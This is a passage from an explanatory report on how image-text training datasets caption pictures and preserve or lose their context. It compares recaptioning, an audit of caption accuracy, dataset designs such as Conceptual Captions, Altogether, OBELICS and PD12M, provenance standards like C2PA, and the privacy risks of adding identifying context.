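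*Z-Image* (2025), a report on an image generator, describes giving the captioner metadata for each picture, which significantly reduced its mistakes in naming public figures, landmarks and events. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes "knowledge captions", which add background information to what is visible. Both methods add context to the captions a generator learns from, but a caption that mentions an event doesn't record which page the information came from.

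*MetaCaptioner* (2025) includes a riskier prompt, which instructs a model to identify people, places and historical events from visual cues and its own knowledge, and to be explicit and precise whenever possible. This could work for the Eiffel Tower, but for an unknown woman on an ordinary platform, the model might name the wrong war, which a developer would find harder to notice than a missing name.

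News captioning systems avoid some of this guesswork by starting from an article. *Rule-driven News Captioning* (2024) extracts the names of people, organisations and places from the article and uses a version of CLIP, retrained on news, to choose the ones that best fit the picture. *Beyond Vision* (Nguyen, Dao and colleagues, 2025) adds facts from outside texts because a picture often cannot show the background, time or outcome of an event.

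*Institutional Books* (2026) applies the idea to digitised books by giving its captioner each illustration along with the text of the same page. The project skips bookplates, stamps and seals because it considers them largely self-explanatory or without content that needs describing. Skipping them saves computing time but leaves out evidence about a book's history, since a bookplate or library stamp can show who owned it.

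### The October 2026 audit

In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), Oh, Park and colleagues developed a way to check recaptioned datasets before anyone trains a generator on them. They also wrote new captions for about 490 million pictures and compared samples of the new captions with earlier ones for the same pictures.

The audit uses only the first 64 words of each caption to limit the advantage of long captions. A language model splits this text into single claims of eight types, shown here with invented examples.

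| Type of claim | Example from the platform photograph |
|---|---|
| Object | A suitcase |
| Attribute | The suitcase is brown |
| Relation | The suitcase stands beside the woman |
| Count | Three people are waiting |
| Style | A black-and-white photograph |
| Camera | A view from eye level |
| Lighting | Soft daylight |
| Written text | "Platform 2" on a sign |

Two vision-language models, Qwen and Gemma, then judge whether the picture supports each claim. If s is the number of supported claims in a caption, u the number of unsupported ones and n the total, the audit reports the average of s and the error rate

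ρ = (sum of u over all captions) / (sum of n over all captions).

The table gives Gemma's results for about 5,000 captions per set. Gemma is the more independent judge because a Qwen model generated the new captions.

| Source of the pictures | Supported claims per caption: earlier | New | Unsupported claims: earlier | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp | 8.00 | 12.94 | 21.9% | 8.1% |
| LAION-pop | 10.22 | 13.61 | 11.3% | 6.0% |
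| PD12M | 8.23 | 13.53 | 13.1% | 6.6% |
| Danbooru, a collection of anime pictures | 6.15 | 11.85 | 23.5% | 9.4% |

The earlier captions for DataComp come from Recap-DataComp-1B. Only 26% of them reach 64 words, so part of the gap in supported claims comes from their length. The new captions still did better on LAION-pop, where both sets were about equally long.

To test how much their instructions mattered, Oh and colleagues also gave their captioner the simple request that Li and colleagues had used. On DataComp pictures, the simple request produced 10.07 supported claims per caption and an error rate of 5.7%, while their own detailed instructions produced 13.07 and 8.0%. Since the detailed instructions slightly increased the error rate, the large drop in errors since Recap-DataComp-1B probably comes from better captioning models.

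In a small check against human judgement, seven volunteers made 217 judgements about 137 claims, without knowing which captions the claims came from. On 43 claims with a settled human answer, each judge agreed with the volunteers about 84% or 85% of the time, give or take 10 points. The volunteers rejected none of the claims from the new captions but were uncertain about a fifth of them.

The eight types leave out source, date, author and purpose. The instructions for extracting claims exclude metadata, and the judges must ignore outside knowledge and answer "no" if a claim lacks visible support. If a caption truthfully called the woman an evacuee, the audit could count that as an error. A caption saying she was "waiting for a train" would pass, and so would an equally careful description of an actor in a film. These rules are reasonable for testing whether captions fit pictures, but a developer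 who used the test to choose captions would favour captions without context.

### Five ways to handle the original text

Several datasets treat the original text differently. The table imagines what each approach might store for the platform photograph.

| Dataset or method | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | "a woman waits for a train" |
| Altogether | "An archive photo of a woman in a dark coat standing beside a brown suitcase on a station platform" |
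| WIT | The printed caption, the alt text, the page title and the text of the section, in separate fields |
| OBELICS | The article, with the photograph in its original position |
| PD12M | "The image shows a woman with a suitcase on a platform", along with the collection and the licence |

#### Conceptual Captions

Google built Conceptual Captions in 2018 from alt text. Its software removed dates and many place names, and replaced people's names with general terms, so "Harrison Ford" became "actor". One alt text described a Pakistani worker clearing the debris of a hotel in Balakot in November 2005, a month after an earthquake. The dataset's caption says only that a worker helps to clear the debris.

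The caption in the table assumes that the newspaper had used its printed caption as alt text. Google wanted captions that models could learn to write from pictures alone, and human raters approved about 90% of a sample. The method suits that aim, but by design it describes different events in the same words. The larger 2021 version dropped most of these replacements and substituted a placeholder for people's names.

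#### Altogether

In *Altogether*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) assume that whoever posted a picture probably knows the most about it. The poster may know that an animal is an iguana, where a hired annotator would write "lizard". They therefore asked annotators to correct and extend the alt text of about 23,000 pictures instead of writing new captions. Over two rounds of editing, the average length of the text grew from 13 words to 83.

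They then trained a captioner on the results. Its formula resembles OpenAI's but adds the alt text, t′:

L = Σ log P(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁, t′, F(x)).

The captioner misidentified a great grey owl as a northern saw-whet owl when it had no alt text, but got the species right when given the correct name as alt text. When the researchers supplied "a bird and a dog" as the alt text, its caption left out the dog.

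A test on 500 Wikipedia pictures measured how well the noun phrases in each caption matched those in captions written by annotators. The captioner scored 25.2 with the alt text and 19.2 without it, while GPT-4o, which saw only the pictures, scored 5.0. The annotators also started from the alt text, so captions that keep it have an advantage in this test.

Generators also benefited. With long descriptions as prompts, the CLIP score was 28.0 after training on alt text, 29.3 after training mostly on new captions written without it, and 29.8 after training on captions that revised it. For CLIP-type models, average accuracy on 26 classification tasks was highest with the original alt text, at 59.3%, compared with 53.8% with revised alt text and 44.5% with captions written without alt text. Xu and colleagues suspect that their captioner is too small to carry over everything in the alt text.

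The method preserves names for visible things but is less suited to facts that the picture doesn't show, because it has annotators remove whatever they cannot find in the picture. An alt text such as "One of the last to get out before the town fell" might lose the part that explains the photograph.

#### WIT and OBELICS

WIT, which Google released in 2021, takes its pictures from Wikipedia in 108 languages. It has 11.5 million unique pictures and stores each one with the page title, the section's title and text, and the caption shown on the page. Kreiss and colleagues note that few of the pictures have alt text, and that this text is often only a file name. In their experiments on Wikipedia pictures, models wrote better descriptions and captions when they also received the surrounding text.

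OBELICS, which Hugging Face and its partners released in 2023, keeps whole documents: 141 million web pages with 353 million pictures, each in its place among the paragraphs, along with each page's address. Ten photographs from one article about an evacuation would stay together, whereas LAION-5B would separate them. Hugging Face and its partners found in tests that models trained on these documents needed fewer pictures than models trained on separate LAION pairs to reach a given score on tasks such as answering questions about pictures. They did not test image generation.

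Both datasets preserve the page where the software found a picture, which may not be where the picture first appeared. If a blog had copied the platform photograph into a post about packing for a holiday, OBELICS would keep the blog's account. A reader could at least look up the blog and question that account.

#### PD12M

PD12M, which the company Spawning released in 2024, has 12.4 million pictures that are in the public domain or free of copyright restrictions. Many come from museums, libraries and Wikimedia Commons. The table records the source and licence of each picture, and Spawning hosts copies so that links don't break. The platform photograph could enter the dataset only if its copyright holder gave up the rights.

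A model wrote PD12M's captions, and they are very uniform. Oh and colleagues found that 99.98% open with a stock phrase such as "The image shows". A museum's catalogue may contain much more information about a picture than its PD12M caption does.

Public-domain status also doesn't settle whether people should use a picture. Ovesen's 1910 photograph of the crying child is old enough to be out of copyright in many countries, but Odumosu's objection to displaying it without explanation would still apply.

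### Datasheets, archives and signatures

Documentation can preserve context without changing any captions. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, the kind of questionnaire LAION filled in for LAION-5B. But a datasheet describes a collection as a whole, so even a perfect one would not identify who took the platform photograph.

Records for each entry can do more. Oh and colleagues store the source dataset, a link or other key to the original entry, and digital fingerprints that identify the text. They also publish a machine-readable file about each dataset's limits, biases and personal information. An auditor can use these records to trace a new caption back to the web caption it replaced, but no further if the older dataset never stored the newspaper's page.

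In *Lessons from Archives* (2020), Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru argued that dataset builders should learn from archivists. Archives have written policies on what they collect and why, professional staff who describe the material, and codes of ethics. Some archives also involve the communities that appear in their collections. An archivist who accepted Lind's negatives would ask for the dates, keep the rolls together and record who donated them.

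This would address the loss of sources when images are collected, but datasets would be much smaller, since no archive could interview the owners of 5.85 billion pictures. Archives also make mistakes, and the Danish postcard shows that an original title can insult the person in the picture. Archival practice helps because later staff can add an explanation without deleting the old title.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for signed provenance data on individual files. A camera or editing program writes a record, which may include the date, the device and any edits. It then computes a fingerprint of the file and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that neither the picture nor the record has changed since they were signed.

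A record with a valid signature can still be false or misleading. Someone could use a signing camera to photograph an actor in a refugee tent and get a genuine record of a staged scene. The newspaper could sign its scan of the 1999 photograph today, but that would prove only that the newspaper vouches for the date. Many websites also strip these records when they process uploads, and a dataset builder who resizes a picture breaks the match with its fingerprint. To benefit from C2PA, dataset builders would have to check each record at download and store the result.

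### Which method addresses which problem

A caption can change what a generator learns, while a source record mainly helps people who investigate the dataset. Few methods do both.

| Method | Mixed meanings | Lost sources |
|---|---|---|
| Recaptioning from the picture alone | Helps when the meanings look different | No, and it can remove clues |
| Conceptual Captions | No | No, and it removes names and dates |
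| Altogether | Helps, especially when the alt text is specific | Keeps some clues from the alt text |
| Captioning with text from the page | Can help even when pictures look alike | Restores some facts but not necessarily the source |
| WIT and OBELICS | Can help if training uses the surrounding text | Yes, for the page where the software found the picture |
| PD12M | Helps as recaptioning does | Keeps the collection and the licence |
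| Datasheets | No | Only for the dataset as a whole |
| Archival practice | Can help if training uses the catalogue | Yes, where the facts are known |
| C2PA | No, unless training uses the record | Yes, while the record stays attached |

The entries about mixed meanings are mostly inferences from how each method works. The published tests measure how well generators follow prompts and models classify pictures. A direct test would train identical generators on different captions for the same pictures, then compare what they produce for words such as "archive".

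Generating new captions is faster than recovering the original sources, but it restores less context. Oh and colleagues estimate that their captions took 12,700 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, or about 66 days on eight chips. At that rate, captioning all of LAION-5B would take roughly 150,000 hours, which a large company could afford. Recovering sources takes longer because someone has to find pages that may no longer exist. People building new datasets can avoid much of that work by saving each page's address and text when they collect the picture.

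### When context exposes people

The facts that restore a picture's context can also identify the people in it. If the caption includes "Kestrov, 3 May 1999", somebody might work out who the woman in the picture is. That would help historians, but it would also help anyone who wanted to harm the people who fled. Conceptual Captions removes the place and date, which gives her some protection.

Even captions written from the picture alone can reveal personal information. Oh and colleagues' captioner copies legible writing, so its captions may contain names and contact details. The researchers published the captions unchanged, with a warning and a way to request removal, and left the filtering to users. A captioner that processed the résumés in CommonPool could transcribe an applicant's phone number and make it searchable.

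Names also let users ask a generator for a particular person. For example, Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues got a near-copy of Ann Graham Lotz's portrait by prompting Stable Diffusion with only her name. If the caption had said only "a smiling woman", that picture would have been harder to request by name.

Developers can reduce this conflict by separating the context used for training from the context used for auditing. They could train on a caption such as "press photograph of a woman leaving a town under attack", which distinguishes the picture from an advertisement without identifying her. The date, the page address and the photographer's name could go into a restricted record for auditors. Someone would still have to decide who may see the record, and the people in the pictures would need a way to find out that it exists.
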